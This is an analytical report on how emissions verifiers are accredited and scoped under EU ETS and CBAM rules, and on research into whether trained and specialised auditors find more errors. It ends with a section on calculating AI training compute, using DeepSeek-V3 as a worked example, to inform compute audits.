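The best argument for approving firms is that emissions verification often needs more skills than one person has. Checking the nitric acid plant took four people, and a certificate for any one of them would not have shown whether the others were competent. When an accreditation body accredits a firm, it can examine how the firm assembles such teams and what the firm does when a skill is missing.

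Firms are also better placed to pay for mistakes. Suppose the nitric acid plant's error had come to light only after the operator surrendered too few allowances. At €100 per tonne, the penalty on the 3,050 missing tonnes would be €305,000 before adjusting for inflation, and the operator might try to recover some of it from whoever signed the report. Under EA-6/03, the firm must show the accreditation body what it told its insurer about such risks, although the body doesn't decide how much cover the firm needs. In Australia, individual auditors must make sure they have adequate professional indemnity insurance. The Clean Energy Regulator warns them that generic policies may not cover all their work and that insurers usually charge auditors more than consultants.

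A firm can also keep its records together more easily than an individual can. Australian team leaders must keep audit records for five years, even if they change jobs. The regulator suggests that they write a right of access to the records into their employment contracts. This is practical, but an auditor with a personal registration still depends on a former employer's cooperation or on legal action to get the records.

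The main argument for approving individuals is that skill leaves a firm when its staff leave. If a verifier's only two auditors for nitric acid plants resign in January, the firm's certificate still covers those plants, and its clients still have to submit verified reports by 31 March. The AVR requires the firm to tell the accreditation body promptly about significant changes and forbids it to take on work it can't staff. But the firm itself decides whether its remaining people are good enough, at the time when it has the most to lose by saying no. California's minimum of two accredited lead verifiers is a crude rule, but a regulator can check it by counting.

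Personal approval also makes it harder for a poor auditor to start again elsewhere. If an Australian auditor is suspended or has to take extra training, that decision still applies when they change employers. In the EU, a suspension applies to the firm. An auditor whose work caused it could join another verifier, which would have to evaluate them but might never learn why they left.

A regulator that approves thousands of people individually can't watch all of them work, so it is likely to rely on things that are easy to document, such as degrees and hours. The European system gets closer to testing ability because someone who knows the job has to see each auditor do it. But that person usually works for the auditor's own firm, and the accreditation body sees only a sample.

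California's combination of the two looks like the most robust design. The firm is responsible for resources and conflicts of interest, while the regulator keeps its own record of who can lead a team and in which sectors. A new field could adopt this design without the three-year wait for training. It would be especially useful for compute audits because AI developers can afford to hire away the few people who know how to check a large training run, and a firm could then easily remain certified after losing the expertise that qualified it.

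## How do activity scopes limit what a verifier may sign?

Under Article 35 of the AVR, a verifier may issue a report only to an operator whose activity falls within the verifier's scope of accreditation. A firm whose certificate covers oil refining but not nitric acid can't sign a nitric acid plant's report, even if it has just hired an excellent nitric acid auditor. It must first ask its national accreditation body to extend the certificate.

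The scope limit applies when the firm issues the report. The European Commission's 2025 guidance on verifying fuel suppliers lets a firm sign a contract with a client while its accreditation application is pending, as long as it holds the accreditation before it issues the report. If the accreditation body rejects the application, the client has to find another verifier, possibly close to the deadline.

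Operators can look up a verifier's scope in a public database. Verifiers must also name the relevant scope for each job in the plans they send to the accreditation body every November, so a firm working outside its scope would have to conceal this or rely on nobody noticing.

### Sixteen groups and several ways of drawing them

Annex I of the AVR sorts activities into 16 groups. The last column below shows how accreditation bodies cluster these groups when they plan their checks.

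| Group | What it covers | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Burning only commercial standard fuels, or natural gas at installations below a size limit | A |
| 1b | Burning any fuel | A |
| 1c | Fuel suppliers' emissions reports | None (added later) |
| 2 | Oil refining | C |
| 3 | Coke, metal ore roasting and sintering, iron and steel | D |
| 4 | Other metal production and processing, including secondary aluminium | D |
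| 5 | Primary aluminium and alumina | D |
| 6 | Cement, lime, glass, ceramics, mineral wool and gypsum products | B |
| 7 | Pulp and paper | A |
| 8 | Ammonia, hydrogen, bulk organic chemicals, carbon black and soda ash | C |
| 9 | Nitric acid, adipic acid, glyoxal and glyoxylic acid | E |
| 10 | Capturing greenhouse gases and transporting them to storage | F |
| 11 | Storing greenhouse gases underground | F |
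| 12 | Aviation | G |
| 98 | Data that determine free allowances | H |
| 99 | Other activities that a country has added to the system | I |

Most groups are based on an industrial process. Refining has its own group. Group 6 combines industries that look quite different, but most of them heat minerals containing carbonates, which release carbon dioxide as they break down. The plants in group 9 must all account for N2O. The European Commission says it grouped activities by their complexity, processes and technical characteristics, and by the competence needed to evaluate them.

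Group 1a covers combustion that is easy to verify, and group 1b covers more difficult cases. The energy content of commercial standard fuels, such as propane, varies very little. Natural gas varies more, but group 1a still covers it at installations that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year. Our gas plant emits 56,100 tonnes, so it falls under 1a. If it also started burning industrial waste, someone would have to sample the waste and analyse its carbon content, and the verifier would need 1b. The distinction lets a new firm start with simple plants before it has the skills for harder ones.

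Group 98 is defined by the type of data being checked rather than the type of plant. Many operators receive some allowances for free, and the number depends partly on how much they produce. A verifier needs group 9 to check a nitric acid plant's emissions, but both 9 and 98 to check its annual report on production levels. Under the rules of European co-operation for Accreditation, a verifier can use group 98 only in sectors it covers. A verifier with groups 2, 9 and 98 can check free allocation data at refineries and nitric acid plants but not at cement works.

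For this work, the team should know how a plant in that sector normally runs, how much of its capacity it typically uses and whether its equipment for reducing emissions is state of the art. An auditor checking only emissions often doesn't need to know how much acid a plant ought to produce.

Group 99 is the catch-all for extra activities that a country brings into the trading system. A verifier's certificate must specify in detail which of these activities the verifier may check. Otherwise, a firm accredited for one of them could claim to be qualified for all.

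An operator may need a verifier whose scope covers several activity groups. A site that makes both ammonia and nitric acid, for example, falls under groups 8 and 9. But a firm that holds the right group isn't necessarily ready to verify every plant in it. A verifier that has only worked in glass factories could hold group 6, which also covers cement. If it took on a cement works, the law would require it to assemble a team that understands that plant, but the firm would decide whether it had done so. Narrower groups would leave less to the firm's judgement but require more applications and assessments, for compute auditors as well as emissions verifiers.

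### What changes from one group to another

The European Commission's 2012 note on competence lists examples of what a verification team should know for each activity. Skills such as sampling data and judging whether an error is material are useful for every activity. The technical knowledge listed differs much more between activities such as fuel combustion, primary aluminium and aviation.

For fuel combustion, the team should know the standard emission factors and which fuels count as commercial standard fuels. It should also recognise less obvious sources, such as flares and scrubbers. A scrubber may use limestone to remove acid gases from the exhaust, and the limestone releases carbon dioxide as it reacts. An auditor could confirm that our plant burned 1,000 terajoules of gas and correctly multiply that by the emission factor of 56.1, but still miss the carbon dioxide from the scrubber.

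Primary aluminium requires knowledge of the production process. A smelter passes electricity through cells containing dissolved alumina. If the alumina runs low, the voltage suddenly rises and the cell produces perfluorocarbons (PFCs), which are very powerful greenhouse gases. This is called an anode effect. The note expects the team to understand two ways of calculating the resulting emissions, one of which uses the excess voltage. The other, the slope method, uses the duration of the anode effects:

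PFC emissions in kg = anode-effect minutes per cell per day × slope factor × tonnes of aluminium produced

Suppose a smelter makes 200,000 tonnes of aluminium a year and its cells average 0.5 minutes of anode effect a day. With a slope factor of 0.143 for carbon tetrafluoride, the main PFC, it emits 14,300 kilograms of the gas a year. One tonne of this gas warms the climate about as much as 6,630 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the year's emissions are equivalent to about 95,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

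Suppose the control software ignores very short anode effects and records an average of only 0.4 minutes, so the report omits about 19,000 tonnes. An auditor used to gas plants could trace the 0.4 from the database to the report and find no mistake. An auditor who knew smelters would be more likely to ask what the software counts as the start of an anode effect. They would also check the slope factor, which depends on the type of cell.

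Much of the difficulty in aviation is deciding which flights belong in the report. The team has to know which flights the trading system excludes and which company is responsible for a leased aircraft. It identifies flights by airline codes or aircraft registrations and should be able to interpret records from Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic. The "site" it visits is wherever the airline manages its monitoring and keeps its data, often an office.

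The team must also understand how airlines measure fuel. One permitted method compares the fuel in the tanks after successive refuellings, while another compares the fuel left when the aircraft parks after each flight. Airlines often buy fuel by volume, but emissions depend on its mass. Assuming a density of 0.80 kilograms per litre when the true figure is 0.78 would overstate the emissions from that fuel by about 2.6%.

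Parts of the note are out of date. For example, under the note, aviation teams should know how to determine the weight of passengers and freight. Airlines once needed those weights for separate reports on the traffic they carried, but Group 12 now covers only emissions data.

The differences between these activities make a good case for separate scopes, because an auditor who is careful in one sector may not know what to look for in another. But the note only records what officials and the experts they consulted thought auditors should know. It has no data on how many more errors a specialist would find.

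### How accreditation bodies cover every group

Having assessors watch a verifier at work in every group it holds would be expensive, so European co-operation for Accreditation combines groups with similar competence requirements into the nine clusters shown in the table. In each accreditation cycle of up to five years, the accreditation body must witness at least one verification in each of the verifier's clusters. It must also review at least one file from every group the verifier holds and, if these include group 1a or 1b, a combustion file every year.

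Groups 1a, 1b, 2, 8 and 9 fall into clusters A, C and E. Over a full five-year cycle, a firm with these groups would face at least three witnessed verifications and eight file reviews, five of them for combustion. A firm with every group except 1c and 99 would face at least eight witnessed verifications and 17 file reviews. The accreditation body can add more where the work is complex or the emissions are large, and it must record its reasons if it does less.

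This saves a lot of effort, but similar groups can still differ in important ways. Cluster D covers both steel and primary aluminium. An accreditation body could watch a firm at a steelworks, review one of its aluminium files and meet the minimum without seeing its staff at a smelter. A file review might not reveal that the auditors failed to ask about short anode effects. The rules partly address this for plants that continuously measure their emissions. If the firm has such clients, assessors must watch it at one of them at least once per cycle.

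Clusters also affect how easily a firm can expand. A refinery specialist that wants to add ammonia stays in cluster C, so it needs to document its competence and pass at least one file review. If it wants to add nitric acid, it moves into cluster E, and assessors must also watch a verification.

A firm may have no suitable work to show before it can sign reports in the new group, so the accreditation body can approve the extension after assessing the firm's competence at its offices, as it can for a new firm with no clients. The firm must then give notice of its verifications so that assessors can watch one of the first in a new cluster, or review a file if the cluster isn't new. Problems at the witnessed job can lead to suspension. The first client still takes a risk, because its verifier has passed an assessment on paper and in interviews but hasn't yet shown assessors that it can do the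 work.

If a verifier has done no work in a group, the accreditation body must suspend or withdraw that group by the next reassessment at the latest. The verifier can keep the group by showing its competence in an equivalent way, for example through a related accreditation with a similar scope.

This rule stops firms from collecting groups to look more qualified than they are. The rule is less helpful in fields with few clients, such as underground carbon storage. A competent firm might lose the group because no storage site hired it, and a new site might then struggle to find a verifier.

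Separate groups also allow milder sanctions. If a firm does poor work at steelworks, the accreditation body can remove group 3 from the firm's accreditation and let it continue to verify paper mills. Without scopes, the body would have to either suspend the whole firm or leave its accreditation intact.

### Adding fuel suppliers to an existing scope

The groups change when the law does. In 2024, the Commission broadened several to match changes in the trading system. Group 8 had covered hydrogen only when plants made it by reforming or partial oxidation, which usually start from fossil fuels. It now covers hydrogen made by any method, including electrolysis, which splits water with electricity. An auditor who trained at gas reformers may know little about electrolysers.

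The same amendments added group 1c. The EU was creating a second trading system, ETS2, for fuels used in buildings, road transport and some smaller industries. The companies that supply the fuel report the emissions, because collecting reports from millions of drivers and households would be impractical.

The European Commission made these suppliers an extension of group 1 rather than a separate group because, according to its 2025 guidance, most of the skills are comparable to those needed for combustion plants. A firm approved for 1a or 1b still needs a separate approval for 1c, but the assessment can focus on what 1c adds.

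The main new task is to find out where the fuel went. The supplier multiplies its emissions by a "scope factor", the share of the fuel used in sectors that ETS2 covers. Suppose it sells 100 million litres of diesel, which would produce about 270,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If 90% goes to road transport and the rest to uses outside ETS2, the correct factor is 0.9, which gives 243,000 tonnes. A supplier that uses 0.8 instead reports 216,000 tonnes and omits 27,000, well above the 5% cut-off for a supplier of this size.

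An auditor with power station experience would know how to convert diesel into emissions but may never have traced fuel through several resellers to its final users. The auditor must also check that a fuel supplier has deducted only fuel that installations in the original trading system have actually used. Some suppliers measure their fuel by methods from energy tax law, so the auditor may need to know those rules too.

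The extra assessment can be short. The Czech accreditation body, ČIA, needs at least 12 hours to add 1c to an existing EU ETS accreditation, according to its letter *Informacni dopis EU ETS 2* (2025). ČIA began accepting applications on 1 September 2025. The Commission's guidance recommends applying in June of the reporting year and no later than September, so Czech firms that wanted to verify 2025 reports had about a month to apply within the recommended period.

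Twelve hours seems reasonable if the accreditation body has already examined how the firm trains and supervises its staff, but it would be too little if the body also had to establish from scratch that the firm could audit data.

### Why CBAM groups goods instead

CBAM, the carbon price on certain imports, needed a different set of groups because it charges for the emissions embedded in a product. An auditor under the EU ETS mainly must establish a site's total emissions. If a foreign site makes both nitric acid and fertiliser, a CBAM auditor must also check how much of the total belongs to each product. The European Commission explains in the CBAM regulation that verifiers need to assess an installation's boundaries "depending on the goods produced", and that separate scopes let accreditation bodies test this against specific criteria.

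The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) set out the new groups and match them to those in the AVR.

| CBAM group | Goods or activity | Corresponding AVR process groups | Also 1a, 1b and 98? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Cement of all kinds, clinker and calcined clay | 6 | Yes |
| II | Ammonia and hydrogen | 8 | Yes |
| III | Nitric acid | 9 | Yes |
| IV | Mixed fertilisers and urea | None | Yes |
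| V | Crude steel, pig iron, direct reduced iron and sintered ore | 3 | Yes |
| VI | Ferro-alloys of manganese, chromium and nickel | 4 | Yes |
| VII | Unwrought aluminium | 4 and 5 | Yes |
| VIII | Products made of iron, steel or aluminium | 4 | Yes |
| L | Capturing, using and storing carbon | 10 and 11 | No |
| LI | Imported electricity | None | No |
| LII | Indirect emissions | None | No |

Some CBAM groups are narrower than the corresponding AVR groups. AVR group 9 covers nitric acid, adipic acid and two other chemicals, while CBAM group III covers only nitric acid. AVR group 98 corresponds to all eight CBAM groups of goods, probably because auditors who check free allocation data have experience dividing a plant's activity among its products. CBAM auditors must know how to collect and report such data whichever goods they work on.

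The mapping lets existing verifiers apply for an extension instead of a new accreditation, which should help CBAM get enough verifiers quickly. The accreditation body must take the existing accreditation into account, but it must still determine whether the firm meets the CBAM requirements. An EU firm applies to its own country's body if that body offers CBAM accreditation. Firms from outside the EU can choose among the bodies that do, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *National accreditation bodies that intend to offer accreditation of verifiers*.

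The table doesn't specify whether a firm needs all the corresponding groups or only one. If one is enough, a firm accredited only for simple gas boilers could apply to extend its scope to nitric acid. The accreditation body should reject the application unless the firm can show that it understands N2O, but the table alone wouldn't prevent the firm from applying.

The mapping also gives little help with urea and mixed fertilisers. The AVR has no process group for them, so the table lists only combustion and free allocation. A verifier's previous accreditation may therefore show that it can check the plant's boilers and production data, but not that it understands how fertiliser is made.

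The table lists no corresponding groups for imported electricity or for indirect emissions, which come from generating the electricity a plant uses. The evidence also differs, because for some imports the verifier has to assess whether the importer may use a power plant's actual emissions instead of a default value. The regulation requires the people who assess verifiers for these two groups to understand such evidence themselves, since they can't rely on a firm's earlier accreditation for similar work.

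## Is there evidence that trained and specialised auditors find more errors?

There is fairly good evidence that auditors with more training report more problems. The evidence is mixed on whether specialised teams make good use of their members' knowledge. None of the studies discussed below tests whether a legal competence rule, such as the AVR's, leads to better audits.

Most of this research comes from outside emissions trading. Researchers rarely know how many errors a report contains, so many of them count the problems auditors record. A higher count can mean auditors missed fewer errors, but it can also mean they reported more trivial matters.

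The count also depends on which auditor gets which job. Suppose a verifier sends its best auditor to a chemical complex with old meters and a beginner to a site with two gas boilers. The best auditor will find more errors, partly because there are more to find. If a researcher instead counts the errors left in the final reports, the same practice makes the best auditor look worse than they are. The most useful studies therefore compare audits of the same client or of very similar clients.

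### Mixed teams in greenhouse gas assurance

Research on emissions auditors has focused on teams that combine accountants with engineers and scientists. In an experiment for the doctoral thesis *Examining the Performance of Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Engagement Teams*, Ekasingh (2015) found that accountants and non-accountants identified different types of risk of material misstatement in an emissions report. This supports the AVR's requirement for sector knowledge in the team.

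Ekasingh also compared three ways of combining the members' work. In some teams, each member worked alone and their answers were pooled. Other teams used a review format, and a third set discussed the risks as a group. The first two kinds of team did about equally well, and the teams that held discussions did no better. Ekasingh attributes this to teams losing some of their members' ideas when they have to discuss and reconcile them. A lead auditor could reduce this loss by asking everyone for a written list of risks before the planning meeting.

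Practitioners seem to have a higher opinion of discussion. In *The Effect of Diversity and the Mediating Role of Elaboration*, Ekasingh, Simnett and Green (2019) asked practitioners about past engagements and found that they rated their team as more effective when its members had sufficiently explained their different perspectives. Educational diversity didn't raise the ratings directly, but it helped indirectly because members of educationally diverse teams were more likely to feel they had explained enough.

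The experiment is better evidence here, since people may remember an audit as successful simply because the team talked well. But it covers only the planning stage, and discussion might be more useful later, when an expert has to explain to an auditor why a reading is impossible. The auditor may still give the expert's evidence too much or too little weight. *Biased Evidence Processing by Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Teams* (Kim, Green and Johnstone, 2016) addresses this bias.

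Neither the experiment nor the survey measured how many errors teams found in real emissions reports. Larger studies of other kinds of audit come closer to measuring this.

### Training and experience in factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands pay "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers follow rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

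Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare different teams at the same factory. The results therefore can't be due to some factories always being worse than others. The researchers also adjusted for team size, the year, the number of earlier audits and whether the factory knew the auditors were coming.

| Difference between audits | Difference in reported violations |
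|---|---|
| One more course in audit skills | 0.14 more (2%) |
| A team member with a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| Training in a certification scheme's protocol | No clear difference |
| Training by the brand | No clear difference |
| A team member who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| An all-female team instead of an all-male one | 0.35 more (6%) |
| A mixed team instead of an all-male one | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
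| The factory or its agent paying instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |

The courses in audit skills taught auditors how to interpret national labour laws and detect manipulated payrolls, among other things. Each course had a small effect. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

The published coefficients imply that a team reports roughly 20% more violations if its longest-serving member has been with the company for five years instead of one, and that another five years would add much less.

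The result for graduate degrees is of limited use because 87% of the teams had no one with a master's. Nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree, which Australia requires of its registered auditors, so the study can't show whether having one matters. Practical training made a measurable difference but training in a scheme's protocol did not, which fits the European guidance that qualifications and courses alone don't demonstrate competence.

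Sending better-trained auditors to worse factories could have skewed the results. The company told the researchers that it assigned auditors according to their languages, their availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor. The researchers also reran the analysis using the average training and experience at the local office instead of the team's. Picking a strong auditor for a difficult factory hardly changes the office average, so this should remove most of the effect of such choices. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

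This is persuasive, although Short and colleagues accept that factors they couldn't observe may have influenced the results, and they call for randomised experiments. The larger weakness is that they measured the number of violations recorded, so poor first-aid supplies count as much as forced labour. Nobody went back to the factories to check what the teams had missed.

Training is only one explanation for good or bad audits. The difference associated with who paid is about as large as the effect of four courses. In the carbon credit market, Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) describes research that blames bad audits on auditors' self-serving bias. Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reports that a trade body for auditors rejects the criticism.

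### Why training can lead to fewer findings

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains its own drug factory inspectors, and some of its courses appear to make them less likely to find serious problems. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a draft paper by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, examined 14,162 inspections of 3,753 factories by 783 inspectors between 1990 and 2003. It looked at whether each inspection found conditions bad enough for the FDA to recommend sanctions or other official action.

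Inspectors who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to reach that result. A course on manufacturing active ingredients lowered the probability by about 33 points, and a course on inspections before a drug's approval lowered it by about 22, though the statistical evidence for the last effect is weaker.

Two of these three courses were associated with fewer findings, but fewer findings don't always mean worse inspections. The courses more plausibly taught different things. An inspector who understands sterilisation may recognise a hazard that others miss, while one who understands how factories make active ingredients may realise that an odd-looking process is harmless. Emissions auditors also need to know when a check is unnecessary. For example, an auditor who knows that the energy content of propane hardly varies won't ask a small boiler operator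 for laboratory tests.

How inspectors are assigned could explain part of the pattern, since they may take a course because they are about to inspect a particular kind of factory. Macher and colleagues adjusted for the products each factory made and, in one version, for individual differences between the factories with the most inspections. The FDA also tries to vary which inspectors visit which factories.

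In the draft, inspectors who had done ten inspections in the past year were 20 percentage points more likely to find serious problems than those who had done five. Inspections done one to two years earlier generally made no clear difference. The published version, *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (2011), also attributes differences between inspectors partly to training and experience. But Short and colleagues cite it as evidence that more experienced government inspectors are less strict. Recent practice might make inspectors better at finding problems while a long career makes them more lenient, but it would be unwise to base a minimum number of audits on this research.

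Individual inspectors also differed widely. The strictest inspector was 44 points more likely than the average one to find serious problems, even after the adjustments. An agency may therefore reach a different conclusion about the same factory if it sends a different inspector.

### Does knowing the client help?

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied FDA inspections of medical device factories. They looked at whether a factory later had to recall a product, instead of counting violations. Ball argued in Today's Medical Developments, a trade publication, that recalls are a more objective measure because they are "hard to manipulate". Fewer violations could mean either that the factory had improved or that the inspector had become complacent.

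DOTmed's *New study reveals medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) describes data on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 factories over seven years. Compared with an inspector's first visit to a factory, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably at first but became unreliable as inspectors gained experience at the same site.

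Siemsen suggests that managers relax their standards once they know the inspector. The FDA may also send the same inspectors back to factories that already have problems, which would explain some of the extra recalls.

These results concern experience with one site, so they don't contradict the finding that general experience helps. They are consistent with the factory audits, in which teams with a returning auditor reported 4% fewer violations. An emissions auditor could get better at verifying nitric acid plants every year while becoming less useful at a plant they keep returning to.

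The AVR makes lead auditors take a break after five years at the same installation. California requires companies to change their verification firm every six years, as Short and colleagues note. The device study suggests problems may begin by the second or third visit, although FDA inspections can be further apart than yearly emissions checks. The study also doesn't measure what a new auditor would miss while learning how the plant works. The research supports rotation in general but can't establish how many years a lead auditor should stay.

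### Do industry specialists do better audits?

Activity scopes are based on the assumption that auditors do better work in industries they know. The most direct evidence comes from financial auditing, because large audit firms also specialise by industry.

Researchers have often called an auditor a specialist if it audits a large share of an industry. The companies that choose such auditors may be larger and better run than others, so their accounts may contain fewer errors whoever audits them. To account for this, Minutti-Meza (2013), in *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, compared specialists' clients with similar clients of other auditors. He found no evidence of a difference in the usual measures of audit quality, and got the same result when he looked at companies that had switched auditors.

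Minutti-Meza concludes only that market share is an unreliable indicator of quality and that earlier studies hadn't fully separated the auditor's influence from the client's characteristics. Industry knowledge may still be useful. For emissions verifiers, this means that having many refinery clients isn't good evidence of skill at verifying refineries.

*Industry-Specific Knowledge Transfer in Audit Firms* (2021), a working paper on mergers between Chinese audit firms, is better suited to testing the value of knowledge. For example, when a firm that knows the steel industry well merges with one that doesn't, the weaker firm's steel clients gain access to the stronger firm's expertise. Financial misstatements fell among such clients compared with the merged firm's other clients. Since all of these clients went through the merger, a general change such as new management is an unlikely explanation.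 The improvement could still have another cause, such as closer supervision of the weaker firm's old clients.

Knowledge may help partly by leading auditors to do more work. Cahan, Che and colleagues (2023) studied records of the hours each person worked at one of the four largest audit firms and found that teams with more industry knowledge put in more effort (*Do Audit Teams Affect Audit Production and Quality?*). The rest of their evidence was mixed. The extra hours could also arise because a firm may assign its most knowledgeable people to the jobs that need the most time.

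Experiments avoid that problem, because the researchers decide who reviews which file. In *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002), seniors, who are less experienced than managers, found more mechanical errors, while managers found more conceptual ones. At the nitric acid plant, a wrong sum in the annual total would be a mechanical error, and treating three days of readings at exactly 400 as the true concentration would be a conceptual one.

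This gives some support to the AVR's rule that a reviewer must be as competent as a lead auditor. Journal of Accountancy describes an experiment with 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm, in which people who carried out specialised reviews took longer and made more errors than those who reviewed everything. The files were hypothetical and the sample was small, but the result favours a reviewer who reads the whole file over a review divided between juniors who check the sums and managers who check the reasoning.

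### Do competence rules cause any of this?

A competence rule could fail even if training works. Good firms might already train their staff without the rule, and poor firms might choose the easiest course that satisfies it. A strict rule could also leave so few qualified auditors that each has less time for every client. To measure a rule's effect, researchers would have to compare audits from before and after it was introduced, or from two similar schemes where only one has the rule.

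Xu and Andrew's *Competing for the leading role* comes closest to studying a competence rule, but it is a case study of how Australia created its categories of emissions auditor between 2007 and 2019. The government wanted teams that mixed accountants, engineers and environmental specialists, and favoured accountants for the top category. Engineers and environmental auditors objected that accountants knew little about measuring emissions. Accountants disagreed with the government about how much responsibility a team leader should carry. Xu and Andrew conclude that the attempt to rank the professions "essentially failed to meet its original purpose".

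The study doesn't measure changes in audit quality, so it can't settle whether Australia's requirements improved audits. It does show that professions may fight over a competence rule because the rule decides who gets to lead, and that the rule's final wording may reflect that fight as much as evidence about who finds errors.

Sanctions on European verifiers can't answer the question either, because there are too few of them to link to any particular competence requirement.

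Because the CBAM rules set a lower standard for reviewers than the AVR does, researchers may eventually be able to compare how often accreditation bodies find serious gaps in verification files under each system. But many CBAM plants are in other countries and their operators are new to this kind of monitoring, so a simple comparison would have the same selection problem as the early studies of specialist auditors.

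A cheaper way to compare the two standards would be to give people who meet each one the same file with known errors and see how many each group finds, much as a firm could test its own candidates. None of these studies proposes this for compute audits, but a new scheme could run such a test with altered cluster logs before deciding how much training or experience to require.

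## How is training compute calculated, and what must an auditor know about distributed training?

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the model's size by the amount of training data, or by multiplying the number of accelerators by their speed and running time. An auditor should be able to use both methods, because they rely on different records and are prone to different errors.

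### Two formulas for the same total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and let developers choose. For a typical language model, the parameter formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Active parameters are those the model uses to process a given token. A *dense* model uses all its parameters for every token, while some other designs use only a fraction.

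The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change and takes about four operations, bringing the total to six.

The hardware formula is:

training compute = accelerators × peak FLOP/s × seconds × utilisation

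The peak is the highest rate the manufacturer lists for a given number format, and utilisation is the share of that rate the run achieves. Utilisation typically ranges from 20% to 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The chip count and hours come from inventories, job logs and power records.

The parameter formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the passages the model trains on. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. The formula's result is about 6% lower.

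The formula can become unusable when a model trains on long passages, because it omits attention computation. A footnote in the guidelines restricts the formula to models whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the passage length. By that test, the formula would work for a billion-parameter model trained on passages of a billion tokens, so the footnote appears to be a mistake. The 2020 scaling-law paper that the guidelines cite applies the condition to the model's width, the number of values used to represent each token. For a dense model with a width of 7,168, the omission causes little error with passages of 4,096 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the omitted attention computation is about one and a half times as large as everything the formula counts.

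### DeepSeek-V3, calculated both ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with unusually complete figures. It is small by today's standards, but anyone can recompute it. The model has 37 billion active parameters. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, it processed 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

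DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, or 9.59 billion seconds of chip time. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak rates of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of its large multiplications in 8-bit and the rest in more precise formats. Its cost table doesn't include utilisation, so an outsider has to assume a value.

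| Assumed utilisation | Result with the 16-bit peak | Result with the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 1.64 × 10^24 | 3.28 × 10^24 |
| 34.6% | 3.28 × 10^24 | 6.57 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 4.74 × 10^24 | 9.49 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 5.69 × 10^24 | 1.14 × 10^25 |

The hardware formula gives the same result as the parameter formula when utilisation is 34.6% of the 16-bit peak or 17.3% of the 8-bit peak. Both percentages describe the same speed, about 343 trillion operations a second per chip. The error comes from multiplying a utilisation measured against one peak by the other peak, which doubles or halves the result.

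For DeepSeek-V3, this could change the legal outcome. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. With the 8-bit peak, 50% utilisation puts the model 5% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and 60% puts it above. The parameter formula puts it at about a third of the threshold. The guidelines count operations in all formats equally, but a novice might count each 8-bit operation as half because it is less precise.

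Choosing 34.6% because it makes the two formulas agree would not check anything. A utilisation figure from the developer may not provide an independent check either, because engineers often calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the active parameters, then dividing by the cluster's peak rate. If an auditor puts that figure into the hardware formula, the chip count and peak rate cancel out and leave the parameter formula. If the developer had reported only half of its active parameters, the two estimates would match, but both would be half the true value. The auditor therefore needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' activity counters.

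DeepSeek's reported total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours may also be an estimate rather than a sum of its job logs. It is exactly the 180,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. If the company multiplied a typical rate this way, the total could omit time lost to failures.

Reviewers can also miss simpler mistakes, such as a wrong unit. Including the later training stages raises DeepSeek's total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. In an example from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a test of AI research tools, a human annotator accepted a statement that put this total at "2,788M", a thousand times too high. An AI model checking the same statement caught the error. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have needed about 155 years to supply that many GPU-hours.

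### How closely should the two estimates agree?

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average of the two. Their main text specifies the geometric mean, but their annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU threshold and the harmonic mean is 5% below it. An auditor would need the rule to specify which mean to use.

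The Commission's guidelines require only one estimate. A developer may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. By comparison, the cut-off for a material error at the gas plant was 5%.

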